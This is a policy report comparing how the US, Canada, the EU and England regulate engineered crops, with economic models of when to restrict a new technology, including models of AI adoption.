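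The FDA has invited developers of genetically engineered food crops to consult it since 1992. A developer compares the new food with its conventional counterpart, checks any new protein for toxicity and allergic reactions, and sends the FDA a summary. FDA scientists may ask for more information. When they are satisfied, they send a letter saying they have no further questions. The letter is not an approval, and the developer remains legally responsible for the food's safety.

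Consultation is voluntary, but companies have good reason to take part. FDA can take unsafe food off the market, and an added substance that experts do not generally recognise as safe needs formal approval as a food additive. Few food manufacturers would want to buy an ingredient that FDA had never looked at. The Congressional Research Service notes that FDA reaffirmed the voluntary approach in February 2024 guidance that covers gene-edited plants.

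Relying on old statutes let regulators start work quickly, but it also forced new products into categories Congress had designed for other purposes. *Modernizing Regulation so the United States Can Compete and Win* (2026), by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), identifies this mismatch as the root cause of regulatory delays.

In an early example from Miller, scientists in the 1980s removed one gene from a common bacterium that helps ice form on leaves, hoping the altered version would crowd out the natural one and protect crops from frost. The EPA classed the altered bacterium as a pesticide because it considered the natural one a pest. Miller objects that by this logic the EPA could regulate outdoor bin lids because they keep raccoons away. But the example fits poorly with Miller's wider argument, because the legal category was based on the bacterium's intended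 use. It shows that a definition based on use can also cover something harmless.

The division of labour between agencies can leave the most important hazard outside the compulsory review. *USDA Seeks Public Comment on Petition to Deregulate MF1786-1 Soybean* (Aidala, November 2026) describes a soybean engineered to make proteins found in mammals' milk. The obvious concern is that it could harm people with milk allergies, but FDA handles that concern through a voluntary consultation. The compulsory review, by APHIS, covers whether the soybean is a plant pest.

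### Part 340 and how to avoid it

APHIS issued its rules for engineered organisms, known as Part 340, in 1987. The agency had legal power over plant pests, which are organisms that injure plants or cause disease in them. It used that power to regulate engineered plants by treating a plant as a possible pest if its developer had used a plant pest to make it.

The usual way to insert a gene into a plant was to use *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours on plants and naturally transfers some of its own DNA into them. Scientists remove the tumour-causing genes first, so the crop does not get the disease. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) explains that the rule covered most engineered plants of the time because the predominant technique used material from plant pests. In practice, using a particular laboratory method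 triggered regulation, even though a law about plant pests sounds product-based.

The developer of such a plant needs a permit to move it between states or release it in a field trial. Since 1993 developers of some plants have been able to send APHIS a simpler notification instead. To sell the plant without these controls, the developer must petition for "nonregulated status" with evidence that the plant poses no plant-pest risk. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, as in the EU, but on a much narrower question.

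APHIS compares the plant with its unmodified parent. If it finds the new plant unlikely to pose a greater pest risk, it must stop regulating the plant. In July 2025 APHIS announced that it would end its review at that point because it would no longer have jurisdiction. In August 2026 it deregulated a Monsanto corn that tolerates four herbicides and, in some of its tissues, a fifth. According to APHIS's *USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered for Multiple Herbicide Resistance* (2026), the corn was unlikely to pose a greater plant-pest risk than ordinary corn. That finding is quite plausible, but it does not cover whether farmers will spray more herbicide or whether more weeds will become tolerant.

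When a rule applies only to certain methods of genetic modification, developers have a reason to switch methods. Scotts Miracle-Gro, a lawn-care company, developed a Kentucky bluegrass that tolerates glyphosate. It inserted the genes with a gene gun, which fires DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells, and used no DNA from a plant pest. In 2011 USDA agreed that Part 340 did not apply. If the company had used *Agrobacterium* to deliver the same trait, it would have needed permits and a petition. The change of method did not make the grass less likely to spread, and grass pollen can travel a long way on the wind.

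APHIS might also have used its power over noxious weeds, which the Plant Protection Act of 2000 defines broadly enough to include plants that damage crops, public health or the environment. But the agency lists these weeds by botanical group. Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture* points out that an engineered plant therefore counts as a noxious weed only if its ordinary counterpart does. This approach ignores how the plant was engineered, but it also ignores the new trait. USDA declined a petition to regulate the bluegrass as a noxious weed.

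### The SECURE rule and its reversal

APHIS knew that the trigger was out of date. It announced a review of Part 340 in 2004, and in 2008 proposed to consider noxious-weed risks as well as plant-pest risks. It received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. A second proposal, in 2017, again included weed risks but exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced. APHIS withdrew it within the year, after commenters complained that it would hold back innovation and create two inconsistent systems.

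The third attempt succeeded with the SECURE rule of May 2020, the first complete revision of Part 340 since 1987. In it, APHIS (2020) conceded that developers could now engineer a plant without using any plant pest and still produce one that posed a plant-pest risk. In a 2019 order, the president had also told agencies to avoid unjustified distinctions between similar products made with different technologies.

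In the first of its two stages, SECURE exempted plants with a single genetic change of a kind that conventional breeding could have produced. The Breakthrough Institute lists three kinds: a change left when the cell repairs a cut in its DNA on its own, a replacement of one DNA letter, and an added sequence from the plant's natural breeding pool. Developers could ask APHIS to confirm that a plant qualified or decide for themselves, which some consumer groups disliked.

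Other engineered plants went through a "regulatory status review", in which officials considered the plant species, the new trait and the biochemical mechanism that produced the trait. If they found no plausible way for the combination to increase plant-pest risk, Part 340 did not apply to that plant or to later plants with the same combination.

USDA described the new rule as based on an organism's properties. The Breakthrough Institute argues that SECURE is still triggered by process, and that the trigger only changed from the tool the developer used to the type of genetic change the tool made. This is a fair criticism of the exemptions, since a single edit that made a crop tolerate a herbicide was exempt, while two harmless edits could send another crop to review. The criticism is weaker for the status review, which did depend on the trait, although only engineered plants needed one.

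Farming and environmental groups sued in 2021, saying that SECURE had practically abandoned federal oversight. The court struck the rule down on 2 December 2024 on two grounds, which National Law Review's *APHIS Amends Regulations to Conform to Vacatur of SECURE Rule* (2025) describes. The first was that APHIS had left its authority over noxious weeds out of the rule, after arguing in both earlier proposals that it needed to use that authority. The second was that the agency had failed to analyse conflicting scientific evidence about the exemptions for plants that conventional breeding could have produced, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*.

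The court faulted the agency's reasoning. It did not hold that edited plants are dangerous or that a product-based rule is unlawful, so APHIS could in principle adopt similar exemptions again with a better explanation. The court also let past decisions stand, mindful that APHIS had already exempted at least 99 plants. But the ruling restored the pre-2020 rules, including the plant-pest trigger that APHIS had spent 16 years trying to replace.

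USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (May 2026) states that decades of reviews "have not revealed a materially different or distinct set of risks" in engineered plants and microorganisms. USDA asks the public whether APHIS should keep distinguishing them from conventional ones. One option is to drop Part 340 and rely on Part 330, the general rules for plant pests.

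This is evidence for the conclusion that the academies reached in the 1980s, and it comes from an agency that has seen data on many plants. However, the statement covers only plant-pest risk, not allergies or the effects of heavier herbicide use, which APHIS was not assessing under Part 340. Developers also tend to drop plants that perform badly in early tests, so those that reach APHIS are not a random sample of what the technique can produce. The department was also openly looking for ways to deregulate.

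USDA has also been preparing a more modest rule, which would exempt plants that the EPA already regulates and new versions of products that APHIS has already cleared. Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026) reported in June that APHIS had sent it to the White House for review as an interim final rule, a type that can take effect before the public has commented. By July the government's agenda listed it as an ordinary proposal. Bergeson and Hutton's *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (2026) noted in August that USDA had missed its July target for publishing it.

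No replacement has appeared since. In November 2026 APHIS was still inviting comments on petitions under the old rules. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) describes one of them, for an insect-resistant corn.

### Herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape in both countries

The table shows how the Canadian environmental rule and the two American ones apply to the herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape. It lists two versions of the transgenic plant because the delivery method matters in the United States.

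| How the breeder made the plant | Canada | Part 340, before 2020 and since December 2024 | SECURE rule, 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation breeding | Assessment if the tolerance is novel | No APHIS review | No APHIS review |
| One-letter gene edit, with no foreign DNA left | Assessment if the tolerance is novel | Usually no review if no plant-pest DNA remains | Exempt |
| Transgenic, with plant-pest DNA | Assessment if the tolerance is novel | Permit or notification, then a petition | Status review |
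| Transgenic, by gene gun with no plant-pest DNA | Assessment if the tolerance is novel | Usually no review | Status review |

Canada applies one test to all four plants, as its principle requires. If Canadian farmers already grow canola with the same tolerance, a new version may not count as novel, regardless of how the breeder made it. The two transgenic plants would still count as novel foods because of their foreign DNA.

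In the United States, neither rule requires review of the mutation-bred and edited plants, but both require some review of the ordinary transgenic one, even if all of them tolerate the same herbicide through the same enzyme. Under the old rule, a developer can send APHIS an "Am I Regulated?" inquiry to confirm the edited plant's status. The EPA controls the herbicide for all four plants. For the most predictable problem, herbicide-tolerant weeds, that control matters more than the plant's legal status.

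The two transgenic plants show an odd result of the 2024 judgment. SECURE had closed the gap that Scotts used by requiring a status review for a new transgenic trait whether it was inserted with a bacterium or a gene gun. The groups that sued wanted stricter oversight, and their lawsuit restored the longer petition process for plants containing plant-pest DNA. But it also reopened the gap, so a company can again avoid APHIS's review of a transgenic oilseed rape by inserting the gene a different way.

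## The case for provisional rules that change with the evidence

The third position holds that whether to regulate the process or the product depends partly on timing. While a technique is new, nobody knows which properties of its products are dangerous, so regulators restrict the technique and fund research into the suspected hazards. As results arrive, they drop the restrictions that the evidence no longer supports, until the rules depend mainly on each product's properties.

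Economists have a theory of when it is worth waiting to learn more, but advocates of provisional rules usually take as their model the way American biologists and their main public funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), handled recombinant DNA from 1974 onwards.

### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar conference

In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues proposed joining DNA from a monkey virus, SV40, to a virus that infects the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and SV40 can cause tumours in rodents. Berg organised a meeting on laboratory hazards at the Asilomar conference centre in California in January 1973. Some of the scientists there worried more about the harm that caution could do. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned that safety precautions would reduce the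 number of research grants and delay the control of cancer, so "it behooves us to accept some risk".

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore et al., 1974), asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories feared that *E. coli* might pass the new DNA to other bacteria, some of which cause disease. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and asked the NIH to oversee experiments on the hazards and to write guidelines.

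Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the moratorium.

The larger and better-known Asilomar conference followed in February 1975, with about 150 people from 15 countries. The organisers' report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), concluded that most work could go ahead behind suitable barriers. It said that protection should be greatest at the beginning and that scientists should adjust it as they learned more about the risks.

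The statement sorted experiments into four levels of risk. Work with DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature generally needed little more than good laboratory habits. DNA from warm-blooded animals might contain hidden viruses able to infect people, so it needed a more secure laboratory and weakened bacteria. The organisers called these levels "interim assignments". They wanted to postpone a few experiments, such as those with toxin genes.

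The organisers also listed open questions, such as whether laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world and whether added DNA would help them do so. Molecular biologists did not usually study such questions, so they called for joint research with specialists in infection and microbial ecology.

### The NIH guidelines

The NIH issued its guidelines in the summer of 1976. They had a process trigger, covering any experiment that joined pieces of DNA outside a cell to make a molecule able to copy itself in a living one. Their requirements varied with the suspected hazard. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that each permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed a level of physical containment (P) and a level of biological containment (EK). Biological containment meant using organisms unlikely to survive if they escaped.

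| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice in a microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for operations likely to spread droplets |
| P3 | A laboratory with inward airflow and further special equipment |
| P4 | An isolated facility, with all work done through gloves in airtight cabinets |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the gut |
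| EK2 | K-12 bacteria, or the DNA carriers used in them, altered so that they rarely survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals |

The guidelines prohibited some work, including the use of DNA from the most dangerous pathogens and the deliberate release of any recombinant organism. According to the Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, the conditions were stricter than those proposed at Asilomar. The conditions also delayed some permitted work, because by January 1977 the NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems and nobody had submitted an EK3 system.

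The guidelines bound institutions that took federal research money. Talbot, an NIH official, reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. None reached the floor of either house, so private companies complied only if they chose to or if a state or city required it.

### Testing the feared hazards

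At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Other meetings examined viruses and plant diseases.

NIH scientists also tested the original fear. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues worked with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in rodents. They put the virus's complete DNA into K-12 bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. The results, published in 1979, were reassuring. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some preparations with two copies joined end to end did cause infections when injected, but much less readily than the virus itself.

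This was a good test because the researchers chose conditions in which the harm should have been easy to produce and detect. The double-copy result showed that the feared route was possible. But ordinary polyoma was far easier to catch, so putting the virus into bacteria made it less dangerous. The experiment could not show what other genes might do in other organisms, or what might happen if engineered plants were released outdoors.

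The NIH had already relaxed the guidelines considerably in December 1978. It lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous. It also created a procedure through which anyone could propose further changes. The NIH published each proposal for comment at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public and voted, and a named official then decided. After the 1978 revision, the agency changed the guidelines about every three months until at least August 1982, mostly by exempting more experiments and requiring less containment or prior approval for the rest.

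The first big relaxation of the rules came before the polyoma results appeared, and the NIH did not adopt its formal plan for risk research until September 1979. Talbot writes that such experiments supplied part of the scientific support for the changes, but the early changes must have depended more on expert judgement about K-12 and on nobody seeming to get ill.

By 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, and no one had demonstrated a hazard. This record is strong evidence against a common, serious danger to laboratory workers, who would probably have noticed one, but weaker evidence about slow ecological effects, which few of those laboratories were looking for.

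The NIH had several advantages that a crop regulator lacks. The experiments took place indoors, so the NIH could tighten the rules again if something went wrong. Tests in mice produced results fairly quickly. The scientists bound by the rules wanted them relaxed, so they had a reason to help produce the evidence.

### The public and the question of misuse

The same scientists also had a reason to find the evidence reassuring. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) review extensive criticism that Asilomar gave technical experts control of both the discussion and its scope. The participants were mainly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and journalists. They treated regulation as a problem of containing organisms, which molecular biologists were best qualified to solve. The agenda did not include whether society wanted the technology or who should profit from it.

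The conference statement also does not cover deliberate misuse, such as making biological weapons. This is a serious gap, because containment protects people from accidents but does little to stop someone who intends to cause harm. The later evidence would not have filled it, because experiments on the safety of weakened bacteria cannot show what a hostile government might do with stronger ones.

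According to Blue and Hogan, Berg defended the conference by arguing that it succeeded because it concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. This persuasively explains how 150 people reached agreement in four days, but not why no other body took up the remaining questions with the same urgency.

The NIH later admitted outsiders. Its advisory committee began with 14 scientists and added two lay members in 1976 at its own suggestion. In 1978 it expanded to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Local safety committees also had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

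The best evidence that the public could have contributed comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 its city council called a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Defenders of Asilomar can point out that these citizens largely endorsed the experts' rules, but the board's recommendation also shows that including the public earlier need not have led to a ban.

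### The EU's 2026 regulation

The EU has moved in the same direction far more slowly. After the European Court of Justice put gene-edited plants under the full GMO rules in 2018, national governments asked the Commission to study the problem. The study, completed in 2021, concluded that the rules did not suit plants made with certain newer techniques. The Council of the European Union's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) records that the Parliament approved a new law without amendment on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the law applies from 17 July 2028, almost ten years after the judgment.

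The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers two techniques. Targeted mutagenesis changes a plant's DNA at chosen places. Cisgenesis inserts genetic material from the breeders' gene pool, meaning the plant's own species and others that breeders can cross with it. Transgenic plants stay under the old law. So do engineered animals and microorganisms, because the legislators thought less was known about their safety.

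The law divides the plants it covers into two categories. Category 1 plants are those that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant's genetic changes must stay within these limits:

- A substitution or insertion can be at most 20 nucleotides (DNA letters) long, unless the new sequence comes from the gene pool.
- A deletion can be any length.
- Targeted mutagenesis can make no more than three changes in any one protein-coding sequence.
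- DNA from the gene pool must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already exists in the gene pool.
- The total can be no more than 20 changes for each set of chromosomes. The common potato has four sets, so it could have up to 80.

A developer must prove that the plant qualifies before a field trial or sale. For a field trial, a national authority checks the evidence within 30 working days. If the Commission or another member state objects, the Commission decides. For a plant going straight to market, EFSA has 30 working days to give its view and the Commission another 30 to decide. By contrast, Bayer waited more than two years for permission to import its MON 94100 oilseed rape. Verification is much faster because officials check only whether the plant meets the definition and do not assess its risks.

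Once verified, a category 1 plant is exempt from the GMO rules, although ordinary seed and food law still applies. If its composition has changed enough to affect nutrition or the level of undesirable substances, food made from it also needs a risk assessment as a "novel food". All other plants made with the two techniques are in category 2 and still need authorisation, traceability and a GMO label. The amount of safety data required for a category 2 plant depends on the plant, and member states can ban its cultivation.

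Seed from category 1 plants must carry the label "NGT-1", and a public database will list the approved plants. Food made from them needs no such label. Safe Food Advocacy Europe, a campaign group quoted in AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026), objects that this creates "invisible and undetectable" plants. The EU's own network of laboratories accepts that the complaint about detection is partly right, but a food label would not make the plants any easier to detect.

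Organic farmers cannot use category 1 plants, at least until the EU has further considered whether they fit organic principles. But small amounts that unavoidably get into an organic crop do not break the rules.

### A product-based law or a narrower process trigger?

According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, the Parliament describes the law as regulating the final plant rather than the process. This is partly true, since officials examine the DNA of the finished plant and disregard changes that the breeder made and then removed. Herbicide tolerance or production of a known insecticidal substance also disqualifies a plant from category 1, however small the edit.

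A one-letter edit to the ALS gene can make oilseed rape tolerant to herbicides. The edit fits easily within the numerical limits, but the trait puts the plant in category 2, so it needs full authorisation. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union justify this by saying that badly managed herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". That is a reason to regulate all herbicide-tolerant crops, yet a plant with the same change from older mutation breeding remains exempt.

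The law is therefore better described as a narrower process trigger followed by a partly product-based test. A plant has to go through verification only because of how the breeder made it. Even the test for category 1 is mostly about process, since it depends on whether another process could have produced the same DNA. The American SECURE rule drew the same criticism. A change that could have occurred naturally may still be harmful, as the toxins in the Lenape potato were, and a twenty-first change can push a plant into category 2 even if it is harmless.

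As provisional regulation, the law improves on what it replaces. The Commission can amend the limits for category 1 without new legislation if it publishes a report on the science. But it can use this power only when knowledge advances about which genetic changes occur naturally or in conventional breeding. Evidence that category 1 plants had proved harmful, or that category 2 plants had proved safe, would not be enough by itself. The full evaluation of the law's effects is also not due until five to ten years after the first decisions on NGT plants, whereas the NIH was revising its guidelines every few months.

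England's approach is simpler. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, which took practical effect for plants in November 2025, also exempts organisms whose genetic changes could have arisen naturally or through traditional breeding. It sets no numerical limits and excludes no traits, so an edited herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape could qualify. Food from a precision-bred plant needs authorisation but no special label. The Act still regulates by process, because it applies only to organisms made with modern biotechnology. Without fixed numbers, the test is easier to update, but breeders will find it harder to predict whether a plant qualifies.

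### Is the argument really about how much to regulate?

In *Reboot the debate on genetic engineering*, Kuzma, who studies biotechnology policy at North Carolina State University, argues that the debate between product-based and process-based regulation is misleading. Kuzma thinks the two sides mostly disagree about how much regulation they want and should admit it. On this view, "product-based" does not mean "scientific". Scientists can estimate how likely a gene is to spread, but their estimates cannot settle how much spread is acceptable or who should bear the burden of finding out.

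Much in the record supports this argument. People who call for product-based rules in the United States usually also want fewer reviews, while people who defend process-based rules in Europe usually want more. The EU's new law applies only to certain techniques, but admirers could call it product-based because it removes most requirements for many edited plants.

But the choice of trigger also matters. A product trigger can lead to more regulation, as it did for mutation-bred canola in Canada. Someone who favours heavy regulation still has to decide where to apply it, and spending years on one of two identical plants is a poor use of a regulator's time. Kuzma's argument explains much of the politics but does not weaken the complaint about inconsistent treatment.

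### Using molecular profiles to decide what to test

Gould, Amasino and colleagues (2022), in *Toward product-based regulation of crops*, propose a way to complete the move from process-based to product-based regulation. They accept that separate rules for engineered crops "made some sense in the 1980s" but consider them scientifically indefensible now. They want an assessment method that works for both engineering and conventional breeding, because each can alter more crops and more traits than before.

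The proposal relies on laboratory techniques that read a plant's DNA and measure its gene activity, proteins and other chemicals. Regulators would compare this profile with those of varieties that people already grow and eat. A variety with no important differences would need no further safety testing. If the profile showed an unfamiliar compound or a raised level of a toxin, the developer would have to investigate it. This would address the main weakness of Canada's system, which is that "novel" is hard to define, and it would give regulators a growing body of data to learn from.

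One difficulty is deciding which differences matter. Crop varieties already differ in thousands of ways, and the chemistry of a single variety changes in a dry year. Regulators would need a large set of reference profiles before they could say a new plant fell outside the normal range. Even then, an unusual compound might be harmless. If regulators demanded tests for every unexplained difference, the system could become more burdensome than the one it replaced, especially for small breeders of conventional crops who have never needed a safety review.

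A molecular profile also describes only the plant, not what happens on the farm where it grows. The ALS edit changes one DNA letter and may leave the rest of the plant's chemistry almost unchanged, so the oilseed rape's profile could look very ordinary. Regulators would still need a separate rule for the trait, because the profile would contain no information about resistant weeds.

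## When it pays to restrict before the evidence is in

A regulator who restricts a technology while researchers study it gives up the benefits it would have produced in the meantime, but may avoid an irreversible mistake. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, and on whether anyone will know more by the end of the delay. Two people who agree about the risks of a new crop can still disagree about when to release it if they have different views on how people will learn of its harms.

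### Option value

Economists first worked out the theory for land. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming or preserve it. It knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not what the forest is worth, since the forest may contain plants with valuable genes. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it for good. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that this leaves out the choice to preserve the forest for now and decide later. Clearing the forest is irreversible, so waiting is the only way to keep both options open.

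Option value is what a decision-maker gains by putting off an irreversible choice until more information arrives. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and from a similar result that the economist Claude Henry published the same year. Both showed that waiting can be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

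Option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a real prospect of learning. The OECD notes that delay has no benefit if the uncertainty cannot be resolved, and that precautions can also be irreversible. A country cannot recover money it has spent on cutting emissions, just as it cannot quickly undo the warming if it spends nothing. A ban on crops can also have irreversible effects, because a research group that disbands during the ban may never re-form.

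Few people have tried to measure option value. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries. The OECD also cites work by Wesseler in 2000 suggesting that postponing genetically modified crops in Europe had a positive option value.

### A two-period example

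Suppose a technology yields 10 in each of two periods and has a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, releasing it in either period causes an irreversible loss of 150. The table shows the average value of each choice.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
| Wait one period, if waiting reveals the truth | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait one period, if only use reveals the truth | No release | 0 |
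| Run a trial at one-tenth scale that reveals the truth | 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (1 − 15) | 8.5 |
| Release now, if the regulator can stop after one period at a loss of 30 | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 30) | 16 |

A regulator who had to decide immediately and permanently would release the technology, because releasing it is worth 5 and banning it is worth nothing. But if laboratory research can reveal during the first period whether the technology is harmful, waiting is worth 9. The regulator gives up the first period's benefit of 10 but never releases a harmful technology. The option value is therefore 4.

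Waiting doesn't help if only use reveals whether the technology is harmful. The chance of harm is still 10% in the second period, and only one period of benefits remains, so release would be worth 10 − 15 = −5. The regulator would never release the technology and would end up with 0. A small trial is much better because it risks only a tenth of the loss and still allows full release in the second period if the trial goes well. If the regulator can stop a full release easily enough, it doesn't need to start small.

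These results depend on the assumptions. If research finds a real harm only half the time, waiting is worth just 2, so immediate release is better. Waiting is the better choice only if the research has at least a 71% chance of exposing the harm. The trial's value also depends on a small trial doing only a small amount of damage. That is reasonable for a food that might cause allergies, but less so for a plant that can spread by itself. If a small trial could cause the full loss of 150, the trial would be worth −5.

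### When the prospect of learning justifies more caution

In the example, a loss of 10 matters equally whether society is rich or poor. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) drop this assumption and ask whether the prospect of better science should make people more careful today.

In their model, people consume a product that may be toxic. The damage depends on how much has built up over two periods, as with carbon dioxide in the air. Between the periods, scientists learn something about how toxic the product is. The model compares two societies that face the same initial risk but expect research of different quality. The question is whether the society that expects better research consumes less in the first period.

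Better research will let people match their later consumption to the real danger, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to make sacrifices now. But their future exposure will also depend more on what scientists find, which makes the future less predictable, and prudent people respond to that by saving.

The second effect wins only if people's prudence is at least twice their aversion to risk:

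−v‴/v″ ≥ 2 × (−v″/v′)

v is the satisfaction people get from consumption in the second period, and the primes mark its first, second and third derivatives. The fraction on the right measures how much people dislike a gamble, and the one on the left measures how strongly a riskier future leads them to save. Even this condition guarantees more caution only if the risk is small, the risk has just two possible outcomes, or the utility function is one in which tolerance for risk rises or falls linearly with wealth.

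For the utility functions that economists use most, the condition is that a standard measure called relative risk aversion is below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100. A value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe investments. At that value, the prospect of better research would be a reason to consume more now.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. Gollier and colleagues add to their model a rule that people cannot remove the toxic substance faster than it naturally decays. In a simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.5, better research cut optimal first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without this rule, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. When risk aversion was 2, better research and irreversibility pushed consumption in opposite directions, and better research sometimes raised it even with the rule.

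The result concerns only whether expected learning is an extra reason for caution, and a serious danger can justify caution either way. The model also suits harms that accumulate, such as weeds becoming resistant after years of spraying, better than it suits a single event, such as a gene escaping. But the result undermines the general claim that society should always be more careful when it expects to know more later. Gollier and Treich conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that this prescription has "a weak economic basis". Irreversibility is a much better argument for restriction than uncertainty alone.

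### Does knowledge come from time or from use?

Two recent models of AI adoption give nearly opposite advice because they make different assumptions about learning.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case the damage grows with its capabilities and some sectors cannot switch back. People learn about this risk simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely.

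The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up as confidence grows. In the main illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it arrives after 20 years on average. Twenty years without a disaster reduce that chance to about 8%, and forty reduce it to about 3%. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

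A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, but only when the possible damage is large. It would do more damage in a disaster, and more of its benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

In this model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax each sector's use of it, or keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. The second policy regulates by use, so it is closer to a product-based rule than a process-based one, even though the model implies great caution. However, the regulator needs to know roughly how much damage each sector could suffer, which is difficult when nobody has characterised the harm.

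Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" because people discover the danger without using the technology. Gans's alternative is a two-period model in which people learn by using the technology. If it is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period rises with adoption, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

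This gives a regulator a reason to adopt a technology even when its expected damage in the first period exceeds its expected benefit. Suppose the technology yields benefits worth 10 per period but causes damage worth 50 per period if it is harmful. A regulator who expected to learn nothing would adopt it only if the chance of harm was below 20%. A regulator who could learn during the first period whether it was harmful, and withdraw it if so, would accept a chance of up to about 33%, if future gains count as much as present ones.

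The next table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best amount of adoption in the first period. An optimist is a regulator who would adopt the technology even without learning more, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less; pessimists may adopt more |
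| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt less; pessimists do not change |

In the irreversible case with learning from use, an optimist who would otherwise have released the technology everywhere starts smaller, and a pessimist who would otherwise have released it nowhere may try it on a small scale. Both move towards a limited trial, which also did well in the worked example.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that early use might help people learn. Gans accepts that learning in the laboratory works for products such as medicines, which behave much the same in tests as in ordinary use. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Generative AI might discourage students at first, for example, but later give them new ways to learn.

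Regulators can learn about some risks of engineered crops by testing them before release, and about others mainly after farmers plant them. A laboratory can measure the toxins in a potato like the Lenape, so it makes sense to keep such a plant off the market until one has. But a longer wait for approval would reveal little about resistant weeds, which evolve in farmers' fields. The case for releasing crops early to learn from them is weak unless an agency monitors those fields and can act on what it finds.

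Limited trials are meant to provide the benefits of using a technology without its full risks. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. They find that taxing the expected harm works less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each one believes. The EU's step-by-step rule for releasing engineered crops follows similar logic.

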